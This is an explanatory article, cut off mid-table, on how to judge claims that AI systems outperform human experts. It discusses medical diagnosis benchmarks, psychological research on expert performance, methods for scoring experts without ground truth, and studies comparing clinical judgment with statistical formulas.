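# What it would mean for an AI to exceed expert performance

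## What counts as an expert, and whom an AI must beat

An expert is a person with special skill or knowledge in a field, such as a surgeon, a chess grandmaster or a tax lawyer. Psychologists have studied experts since the 1940s, and much of their later work concerns expert performance, which means reproducibly superior performance on tasks that capture the essence of a field. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now often announce that a system has surpassed human experts, usually because it scored higher than some group of people on a test. The meaning of such a claim depends on who those people were, what they had to do and how the testers scored the results.

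A medical example from October 2026 shows how much these details can matter. Microsoft researchers published a test of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. According to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the system solved 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians solved 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. The company announced the result in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), though superintelligence would mean more than a higher test score.

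For an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers chose generalists because the cases range across most of medicine, but in practice a generalist would often refer such a patient to a specialist. The technology site TechCrunch made the same objection to the 2026 version, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

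The task was more lifelike than a multiple-choice exam. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," the head of Microsoft's health unit said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The doctors and the AI both began with two or three sentences about a patient, then typed questions and ordered tests. A language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) held the full case file and released only the findings they asked for. But the 2025 doctors could not look anything up, partly because the published cases, with their answers, are online. They averaged 19.9%, against 79.9% to 85.5% for the main versions of MAI-DxO. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this took away textbooks and colleagues, which doctors ordinarily use, and that 21 generalists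 were too few for broad conclusions. The 2026 figures suggest that references add about 14 percentage points to a generalist's score, a large gain that still leaves most of the gap.

Nori and colleagues took the diagnosis in the published article as correct and had a second language model grade each answer on a five-point scale, counting four or above as right. Physicians regraded a sample of 112 answers and largely agreed with the model's grades. Every patient in the set was ill, so the test could not measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people. The system's lead was smaller, though still clear, on emergency admissions in the 2026 study, where 박 reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians. The result is strong for a comparison with generalists who work alone, by text, on puzzling cases, but it leaves open how the system compares with the specialists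 who would normally take those cases.

### Three senses of "expert"

People use the word "expert" for someone whom others recognise as one, someone who knows a great deal, or someone who measurably does the work better. Many people called experts do not fit all three descriptions.

Recognition is the easiest to establish. Ericsson, Perez and colleagues recount in *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance* that early researchers defined experts by long experience, typically over ten years, or by peer nomination, because objective performance was hard to measure in most fields. AI researchers often do something similar. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, describes its "expert-level" human group mainly by degrees and fields, and reports that 74.4% held doctorates. These credentials are good evidence of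 training but weak evidence that the members are unusually good at predicting experiments, which few doctoral programmes teach or examine.

Written examinations measure knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) compares language models with people who took online assessments on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. The candidates ranged from newcomers to experienced practitioners, so a model that beats them remembers the rules better than a group of mixed experience. The comparison covers only recall and does not test whether the model would catch a badly declared container.

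Measured superiority is the sense of "expert" that matters most for a claim that AI outperforms experts, and the other two, experience and reputation, are poor guides to it. Ericsson and colleagues cite reviews from many fields in which years of experience predicted objective performance badly. One finding was that heart patients were less likely to survive the longer ago their doctor had left medical school, after statistical controls for other factors. A large American military project gave thousands of personnel hands-on tests of tasks from their jobs. Their supervisors' ratings correlated with the results at only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the ratings account for about 4% of the variation in test scores. Supervisors may be rating things that a short test misses, such as effort over a whole year, so the low correlation does not prove them wrong.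 But a good reputation and a good test result are different things, so an AI that beats a group of well-regarded professionals has not necessarily beaten the best performers.

Later psychologists therefore studied people whose superior performance they could reproduce in the laboratory on representative tasks. Such tasks are drawn from what practitioners face in their work, and better practitioners reliably do better on them.

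### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as Microsoft's 304 cases, used to compare AI systems. A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same tasks under specified conditions, such as 36% for generalists with references and 22% for generalists without them. A baseline means very little if the group and conditions aren't given.

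Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which a judgment is scored. Some tasks have none, so someone's opinion has to be used instead. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reported on a Harvard working paper that compared AI and human feedback on unpublished research papers. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' agreement makes the result more credible than the AI judge's verdict alone, but preferring one review to another doesn't show that its criticisms were correct or that the paper improved.

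Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Ericsson and colleagues retell an example from the Second World War, when psychological tests predicted which American pilot candidates would drop out of training, but none predicted to any marked degree how graduates performed in combat. The tests were valid for predicting who would finish flight school, but not for predicting combat performance. AI benchmarks have a further problem, because a system may have been trained on the questions and answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends private test sets for this reason.

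They also recommend that people and machines work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools. This is sensible for comparing abilities, but those conditions can be quite unlike the ones in which one side normally works. For example, working without references is unusual for a doctor but normal for a language model.

### Comparison classes

An AI's comparison class is the group of people it is said to exceed. This might be the average professional, the top tenth of the profession, the best individual, the best team, or experts with their usual tools. The same AI can exceed one class and fall short of another. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, reached the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. *Superhuman?*, an essay by Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, relays a re-examination that put the model at the 69th percentile among all candidates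 and the 48th among those who passed. The last figure is the closest to a comparison with the profession, since the people who pass are the ones who become lawyers.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, which is far better evidence than a win over volunteers. After coaching, however, experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and human length. That result matters for judging whether the AI argues better line for line, but not for judging which side changes more minds when the AI has no such limits.

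Teams raise a similar difficulty. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors who debate each case, and its highest 2025 score came from running several such panels in parallel, while the physicians it was compared with worked alone. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. The team is surely the right comparison for a patient in a well-staffed hospital, but the individual is fairer for a patient whose nearest clinic has only one doctor.

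In an invented example that compares the classes, twelve structural engineers each search the same drawings for 100 planted faults. They find 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 69, 73, 80 and 91, an average of 66. An AI system finds 78.

| Comparison class (all figures invented) | Faults found | The AI, with 78, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average engineer, working alone | 66 | ahead |
| Average engineer with the usual checking software | 81 | behind |
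| Best of the twelve | 91 | behind |
| Best team of three, pooling their notes | 95 | behind |

The developer could truthfully announce that its system outperformed the average expert and beat ten of the twelve engineers. But a building owner who can hire the best of the twelve, or who knows that engineers use checking software, would have little reason to switch to the system.

### How good is the best of a small group?

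Even if the AI had found 93 faults and beaten all twelve, it would not have beaten the best engineer in the profession. A short calculation shows roughly how large the gap is.

A person's rank in a large profession can be defined as the share of colleagues they outperform, from 0 to 1. Someone drawn at random is equally likely to hold any rank, so the chance that their rank is at or below *x* is *x*. The best of *n* people ranks at or below *x* only if all *n* do, which has probability *xⁿ* if the draws are independent. The corresponding density is *n·xⁿ⁻¹*, so the average rank of the best person is the integral of *x · n·xⁿ⁻¹* from 0 to 1, which equals *n*/(*n* + 1). The same result follows without calculus, because *n* random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest point.

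The best of two people therefore stands on average at 2/3, near the 67th percentile, and the best of twelve at 12/13, near the 92nd. In a profession of 13,000, about 1,000 people would on average outrank the best of twelve. A group needs 99 people for its best member to average the 99th percentile. Individual groups vary a good deal around these averages. The best of twelve has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of being in the profession's top tenth, but only about an 11% chance of being in its top hundredth. The same formula applies to attempts at a single task, if the attempts are a random draw from those the profession would make.

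Real groups don't fit the formula's assumptions, because volunteers are not a random draw and a test score is partly luck. The formula puts the best of 21 physicians near the 95th percentile of generalists. In the 2025 study the best of the 21 scored 41%, but each physician completed only about 36 cases. If all 21 had had the same 20% chance of solving any case, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%. So the top score in a small group probably overstates that person's ability. Burnell and colleagues add that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, which is another reason for caution about tests against it. These problems would matter greatly in a close contest, but they don't change the result here, since the AI's 80% is far above 41%.

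### One task, a job and a whole domain

How much of an expert's job a test covers is a separate question from how strong the experts are. When a study in *Science* tested language models on physicians' reasoning, its press release claimed that AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thought the paper excellent but called this claim too optimistic in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model had offered second opinions on what might be wrong with a patient, but it had not made decisions in real time or managed anyone's care.

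Mollick's essay sorts claims by breadth. The narrowest is that an AI beats the average expert at one clearly defined, demanding task, though the best people still beat the AI. A broader claim is that it beats the average expert at every task in some jobs. The broadest is that it does any task better than a human. The gap between the first two is wider than it looks, because the tasks that are easy to test are often not the ones that make a job hard. A diagnostician, for example, also has to weigh the patient's discomfort, the risk of a procedure, the wait for a result and whether the local hospital can run the test, all of which Nori and colleagues list among the things their benchmark left out. An AI could therefore beat the best person at one task in medicine and still be worse than an ordinary doctor at the job. A domain is broader than a job because it includes the different jobs and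 specialties within a field.

### Definitions of "superhuman"

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers made an early attempt to define the term using percentiles. "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) ranked systems against skilled adults, with thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and reserved "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. The scheme was an advance because it made people state whom they were comparing a system with. But it did not come with the data needed to apply it, and as the calculation above shows, the upper thresholds require large samples of skilled people.

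Burnell and colleagues, who build on that work, would place a system along the distribution of human scores for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. The scores would come from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample suits their aim of measuring general intelligence but is of little use for judging expertise. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a cardiologist, so the adult at the 99th percentile for reading heart scans may well have no training in cardiology.

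*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a higher standard. Its definition of superintelligence requires, among other things, that a system surpass groups of human experts in every family of tasks tested. The test for each family divides the AI's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead, which measures how much the lead could vary by chance. A result of 2 or more might count as a pass. A pass is evidence that the lead is real, but the lead may still be too small to matter, because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the lead typically varies by 10 points from task to task, an average lead of 2 points passes with 100 tasks, and an average lead of 0.2 points passes with 10,000.

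*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human baselines as the anchor for progress. It proposes aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot, and it prefers to measure how quickly the system adapts. This makes sense for an engineer choosing what to build, and some systems have surpassed people without imitating them. But because the definition still requires exceeding humans, it needs to specify which humans.

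Research on expert performance suggests defining superhuman expertise as reliably outperforming the best human experts across a domain's representative tasks, judged by outcomes. By that definition, beating twelve good engineers on one set of drawings is only partial evidence of superhuman expertise.

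## Laboratory studies of experts on representative tasks

Psychologists worked out how to measure expertise largely by studying chess players. Tournament results already showed who the stronger players were, so researchers could check whether those players also did better on a laboratory task. Few professions keep such records, and much of the later research tries to make up for this.

### Choosing a move

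Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player, showed people an unfamiliar position from a real tournament game. He asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if the game were their own. In 1938 he covered a tournament of the world's eight best players as a journalist. According to Chess Life (2018), he persuaded five of them to take part in his study, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. He also collected data from chess players on a steamer to Buenos Aires.

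In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) reports that masters chose better moves than weaker players but did not calculate further ahead, though he had expected deeper calculation to explain their better moves. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the task with one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels from master down to club player. He scored each chosen move from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one. Masters chose clearly better moves than the two weakest groups. They examined about as many positions in their heads as players two levels below them (58 against 57 on average) but considered only 3.2 candidate moves, against 6.5. They also looked somewhat deeper than the weakest group, averaging 5.0 half-moves ahead against 2.9. De Groot's finding that masters calculate no further ahead therefore probably holds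 only among players who are already strong.

A single position is still a poor measure of an individual player's skill. In Gobet's sample, differences in chess rating explained only 29% of the variation in move quality. Testing players on more positions gives a better measure because luck averages out. If every position were as informative as this one and the luck in each were independent, ratings would explain 0.29*k*/(1 + 0.29(*k* − 1)) of the variation in the average score on *k* positions, or about 80% for ten positions.

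Longer tests work well in practice. *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (2005) introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which includes two parallel sets of choose-a-move problems. The test was very reliable and predicted ratings well in a representative sample of active players. Ericsson and colleagues report that 10 to 20 minutes of such testing can be nearly as valid a measure of chess skill as the results of 50 to 200 hours of tournament play.

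### Recalling a position

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could do this almost perfectly, and weaker players could not. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon examined whether masters simply have better memories. A master, a good amateur (a class A player) and a beginner each looked at positions for five seconds and then set up what they remembered on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces placed at random.

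| Positions from real games, first attempt | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct, middle game (24 to 26 on the board) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces correct, endgame (12 to 15 on the board) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Share correct, nine further positions from master games | 81% | 49% | 33% |

On the random boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have ordinary short-term memories, with room for about five items, but that each item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces. Players also tended to put down several related pieces in quick succession and then pause, which fits this explanation. The experiment had only three players, who each saw a few random boards. Later researchers compared many such experiments and found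 that stronger players fairly reliably recall random positions better too.

The master's score also depended a good deal on which positions the researchers chose. It was 62% on the first middle-game positions, some of which came from weaker players' games or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that such positions made no sense. The score rose to 81% on nine calmer positions from master games.

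Recall can track chess ratings very closely. Gobet cites a sample of 25 players in which ratings explained 72% of the variation in recall, far more than the 29% for move choice on a single position. The recall sample covered a wider range of players and used more than one position, which would account for some of the difference. But even a perfect correlation would not make recall a test of chess skill, because a camera can record every piece on both real and random boards without being able to play. People can also learn the memory task separately. In 1990 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and a colleague reported that, after about 50 hours of training, someone with no chess experience could recall positions roughly as well as a master.

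A chess player wins by choosing good moves, so a move-choice task measures the skill itself. A recall task measures something that accompanies the skill in people, who acquire both by playing. This difference matters for tests of AI because a machine learns in other ways and may have the recall without the skill. For instance, a written examination may be a fair test of human lawyers if those who remember the law have usually also learned to apply it, but the same score is weaker evidence that a language model can apply it.

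### The expert performance approach

Ericsson and Jacqui Smith generalized de Groot's method in a 1991 book chapter, *Prospects and limits of the empirical study of expertise*. Ericsson (2008), in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*, explains that they were responding to researchers in the 1980s who kept finding experienced, highly educated "experts" who made no better decisions than less skilled colleagues, or sometimes than their own secretaries. He and Smith proposed studying superior performance directly instead of studying people with a reputation for expertise. Harwell and Southwick (2021), in *Beyond 10,000 Hours*, quote a later interview in which Ericsson said he was interested in "people who really can objectively demonstrate their superior performance".

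These studies begin by looking for people who consistently outperform others. A footballer who scores one decisive goal may have been lucky or stood where anyone would have scored. The ancient Greeks dealt with this problem in athletics by building straight, flat tracks and making runners start at the same moment, so that the result depended on the runner.

Next, the researcher tries to reproduce the experts' superior performance in the laboratory. The test situations must come from real work, demand immediate action, and have a right action that others can establish afterwards. People of different ability then face these situations under the same conditions. If the better performers do not reliably score higher, the researcher has not captured their expertise and needs a different task.

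A suitable task can be as simple as having typists all copy the same unfamiliar text. When pianists play from a score they have never seen, the share of notes they get right distinguishes those who specialise in accompanying singers from other pianists. For emergency medicine, Ericsson suggested filming a case from the responsible doctor's viewpoint, stopping the film at each critical decision and asking the viewer what to do. *Using the 'Expert Performance Approach' as a Framework for Improving Understanding* (Williams, Fawver and Hodges, 2017) describes tennis studies in which players watch a life-like film of an opponent and respond to the shot, while pressure-sensitive mats record how quickly and in which direction they move.

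Once researchers can reliably reproduce experts' superior performance in the laboratory, they can trace what produces it. They record eye movements, ask people to think aloud, or give them a second task to see which part of the performance suffers. Good tennis and squash players, for example, can predict where a ball will land before the opponent hits it. In the last stage of the approach, researchers study how performers acquired such abilities and try to train other people in them.

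The approach replaced an earlier habit of studying what was convenient. Ericsson and Ward (2007), in *Capturing the Naturally Occurring Superior Performance of Experts in the Laboratory*, observe that researchers had traditionally avoided the highest levels of achievement and studied basic processes such as memory. But the new method needs situations with a right answer, and Ericsson's medical films would include only situations in which one or two actions are acceptable. Much professional work offers several defensible options, and a test built this way leaves out most of that work.

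### Experience and reputation as predictors

The previous section mentioned reviews in which years of experience were a poor predictor of performance. The best known is a 2005 review by the physician Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues, who collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with time in practice. In 32 of these, performance fell with experience on every outcome measured, and in another 13 it fell on some outcomes. Thirteen found no relationship. Only two found that performance simply rose with experience, on some or all outcomes. The evaluations show that a long career doesn't guarantee up-to-date practice. They don't show that older doctors' patients usually fare worse, because most of them measured knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, which favours recent graduates.

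The American military project described earlier measured performance more directly, by having trained observers check each step as more than 5,000 service members carried out parts of their own jobs. Ericsson and colleagues report that scores rose little with experience after the first year, though helicopter repair technicians kept improving for longer. The tests mainly covered standard procedures, which people may master quickly, and the results might have differed on a test of rare emergencies.

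Reputation has also been a poor predictor of performance. In early studies of medical diagnosis, researchers asked doctors to name the best general physicians they knew and compared those physicians with undistinguished ones. According to Ericsson, the researchers could not show that the nominated physicians were more accurate. In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, he lists stock selection, psychotherapy and forecasting as fields in which people whose peers regard them as experts are sometimes no better than novices. He also cites a study in which expert auditors' assessments differed more from one another than those of less experienced auditors did.

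Ericsson notes in the same introduction, however, that medical specialists are far more likely than advanced medical students to reach the right diagnosis, and that chess masters almost always beat recreational players. Years of work seem to be necessary to reach international level in chess, music or sport, but many people with that much experience never reach it. A human baseline of professionals with an average of 12 years in practice could therefore be strong or mediocre, and the only way to find out is to measure the members on tasks that separate good practitioners from weaker ones.

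### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as well as people. Just as they test many people to draw conclusions about people in general, they need to test many situations, drawn from those that people really meet, to draw conclusions about situations in general. Brunswik called this representative design. In a study published in 1944, an experimenter interrupted a student at intervals over several weeks as she went about her life, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates were very accurate, although people are easy to fool about size in specially built laboratory displays.

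The mix of cases in a test can matter as much as whether each case is real, because a test made up entirely of real cases can still give a badly misleading picture of performance in practice. In an invented example, a radiologist detects 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. On a test with 50 tumours and 50 healthy scans, the radiologist flags 45 tumours and 5 healthy scans, so 90% of the flagged scans show tumours. In a screening clinic where one scan in 100 shows a tumour, the same radiologist flags 90 tumours and 990 healthy scans out of 10,000, so only about 8% of the flagged scans show tumours.

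Brunswik also wanted experiments to preserve the natural connections between the features of a situation. Experimenters often vary each feature independently, which makes the statistics easier but creates combinations that rarely or never occur. Chase and Simon deliberately created such combinations by arranging chess pieces at random. Those boards helped explain masters' memory, but nobody would use them to measure how well someone plays chess.

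Ericsson's method follows Brunswik in taking situations from real life, but it deliberately picks critical ones, because a task that everyone gets right cannot show who is better. This is sensible for ranking people but less suitable for estimating how often someone will make a mistake in an ordinary week, which requires a random sample that includes routine cases. Leaving out routine cases may do little harm when testing human experts, since someone who handles the hardest cases can usually handle the easy ones. An AI system may not have the same pattern of strengths, so a test of it should include both critical and routine cases.

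### When expert intuition deserves trust

James Shanteau, a psychologist at Kansas State University, proposed in 1992 that whether experts in a field develop real skill or only confidence depends mostly on the tasks they do. He sorted professions by how well their members had done in published studies. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters had done well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and stockbrokers had done badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors had done well in some studies and badly in others.

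The successful professions tended to judge things rather than human behaviour, and conditions that stay fairly constant. Their problems recur and can be split into parts, and their members get feedback and accept that some errors are normal. Shanteau drew up this list after seeing which professions had done well, and many of the characteristics occur together, so it is hard to say which matter most. The list still explains the physicians' mixed record rather well, because doctors do some tasks that have these characteristics and some that don't.

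Daniel Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions within seconds. They wrote a joint article, published in 2009, to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the signs an expert can see are reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert needs long practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback. Poker meets the first condition, even though luck makes a good player lose many hands. They concluded that an expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide, because people can feel just as sure where neither condition holds.

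Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Because his predictions kept coming true, his confidence in them presumably grew.

These conditions affect how impressive it is for an AI to beat the experts. In chess or livestock judging, the best people have a skill that took years to build, so exceeding it is an achievement. In stock selection, where recognised experts may do no better than novices, a machine can exceed them without being very skilled. In such fields, a simple statistical formula often does as well as the professionals or better. A test there needs a second point of comparison, such as chance or a simple rule, to show whether the experts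 had any skill to exceed.

### Testing judges when nobody knows the right answer

Fields without good feedback usually lack ground truth as well, which makes their experts hard to test. Shanteau and his colleague David Weiss proposed a way to assess experts without ground truth, adapting the statistician William Cochran's idea for comparing measuring instruments. Someone who can judge a set of cases should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when a case is repeated. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides discrimination (how much the answers differ between cases) by inconsistency (how much they differ when a case is repeated).

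A judge rates each of several cases more than once. Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average ratings across the cases, multiplied by the number of ratings per case. Inconsistency is the variance of the judge's repeated ratings of a single case, averaged over the cases. In the invented example below, three doctors each rate four patients' risk of a heart attack twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

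| Doctor (all figures invented) | Patient A, true risk 20 | Patient B, true risk 40 | Patient C, true risk 60 | Patient D, true risk 80 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and accurate | 18, 22 | 38, 42 | 58, 62 | 78, 82 | 167 |
| Right on average but erratic | 10, 30 | 50, 30 | 50, 70 | 90, 70 | 6.7 |
| Steady and backwards | 82, 78 | 62, 58 | 42, 38 | 22, 18 | 167 |

The steady, accurate doctor's average ratings are 20, 40, 60 and 80. Their variance is about 667, and doubling it for the two ratings per patient gives a discrimination of 1,333. Each pair of ratings has a variance of 8, so the index is 1,333/8, or about 167. The erratic doctor has the same averages, but each pair has a variance of 200, so the index is 6.7. A doctor who rated every patient close to 50 would also score low, because the averages would hardly differ.

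The third doctor thinks the sickest patient is the healthiest but scores exactly as well as the first, because the formula does not include true risk. An error that a judge makes consistently does not lower the score. Real cases are likely to be less extreme, such as a recruiter who consistently prefers tall applicants. A high index is therefore only weak evidence that a judge is good, but a low one is good evidence against a judge, since someone who contradicts themselves on identical cases cannot be right both times. The tester also has to disguise the repeated cases, or people will remember their earlier answers.

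The index is even less informative for AI. Many programs always return the same output for the same input, so their inconsistency is zero. Because the index divides by inconsistency, it is undefined for these programs, and the nearest interpretation is a perfect score for any of them that does not treat all cases alike. Variation between repeated runs can still reveal that a language model is unreliable, but consistency is easy for a machine to achieve and is almost no evidence that its judgments are correct.

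### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to test experts who are asked questions that won't be answered for years, if ever, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt or a reactor to fail. His method, called the classical model, tests them on other questions from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon know. Analysts have used it in fields including nuclear safety, public health and volcanology.

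In a common version, each expert gives three numbers for every quantity, from lowest to highest. The true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. Over 20 questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest number. The calibration score is the probability that a discrepancy at least as large as the expert's would arise by chance if the stated probabilities were accurate.

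An expert whose counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1 gets a calibration score of about 0.97. One whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 gets about 0.0001, because half the true values fell outside ranges that should have held 90% of them. Calibration alone would reward people who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are more concentrated. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a threshold. Even if the second, overconfident expert were three times as informative as the first, the product of that expert's scores would be thousands of times smaller.

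In 33 professional studies conducted since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual limit for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Yet 25 of the studies included at least one expert with acceptable calibration, and usually two or more. Combining the experts' judgments using Cooke's weights gave a better overall score than two simpler methods in 26 of the 33 studies. Part of that advantage arose because the analysts set the weights and scored the result on the same questions. But the weighted combination also beat equal weighting when they set the weights on some questions and tested them on others.

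In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the experts rated higher tended to perform worse when measured. General knowledge was not a good guide to performance either. In one early study, scores on almanac-style questions did not predict scores on professional ones. Experienced and inexperienced people did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced people did much better within it. This contrasts with the studies in which experience made no difference, and it supports Brunswik's point that the questions have to come from the work itself.

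Cooke's scores measure how well people express uncertainty, which is only one part of expertise. An engineer might build excellent dykes and still give ranges that are far too narrow. But Cooke's model does provide a demanding benchmark for forecasts and risk estimates, because an AI that beats the average expert, or an equally weighted panel, might still lose to the same panel weighted by its members' scores.

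### What to ask of a test of AI

Anyone reading that an AI has outperformed experts can ask whether the testers sampled the tasks from practice, whether better practitioners score higher on them, and whether the result is reproducible. The answers can differ within a single study, as they do for Microsoft's diagnostic system, described in the previous section. The 304 test cases involved real patients, but a medical journal had selected them because they were instructive, so they are a poor sample of what doctors see. The researchers could add specialists to check whether better diagnosticians score higher, since specialists ought to beat the generalists on cases from their own fields.

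Reproducibility is the strongest of the three for Microsoft's system, which did about equally well in 2025 and 2026. But both results come from the same set of cases, so they don't show how the system does on others. The emergency admissions in the 2026 study are more informative about that, and its lead on them was smaller.

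## Studies that pit expert judgment against statistical formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole from Illinois prisons. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the offenders would do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count in predicting who would succeed but much less accurate in predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

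In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of statistical formulas. He asked how best to turn a given set of facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone such as a psychologist, loan officer or parole board member combines the facts in their head. In mechanical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines them, so the same facts always lead to the same answer. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of the studies, after a later correction to one of them.

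### The rules of a fair comparison

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, set out the two rules that mattered most to Meehl: the professional and the formula should work from exactly the same data, and the formula should not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. A formula with as many adjustable weights as there are cases can fit those cases perfectly and fail on new ones. Researchers therefore usually build the formula on one group of people and test it on another, or fix the weights in advance. The professional and the formula also have to predict the same cases, and researchers have to know how those cases turned out. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases but the formula had to predict them all.

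Researchers have often broken the same-data rule, nearly always in the professionals' favour. In a 1943 study, college counsellors and an equation both predicted the grades of new students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in men's grades.

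A formula's win over professionals is more convincing when the professionals had extra information. But if the professionals win, that information may be the reason, and a formula that included it might have done as well. Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the formula had more data than the professional.

### How often the formulas won

The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies on topics ranging from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. Neither the type of task nor the professionals' experience made much difference to the pattern. Clinicians did relatively worse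 when the data included an interview, although many of them consider interviews their best source.

In an earlier summary of the same 136 studies, by Grove and Meehl, the formulas won 64, the clinicians won 8, and the other 64, nearly half, were close to ties. A win required a difference about as large as that between getting 60% and 50% of cases right. A tie still favours the formula in practice, because it costs less to use. The clinicians' eight wins came from scattered fields, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to luck and to the clinicians' extra data, which is plausible but which they did not test.

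Two later reviews covered narrower groups of professionals. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found a modest advantage for statistical methods, about 13% in the most rigorous studies. In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They compared how strongly the experts' and the formulas' predictions correlated with later outcomes.

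| Outcome predicted | Correlation for formulas | Correlation for expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

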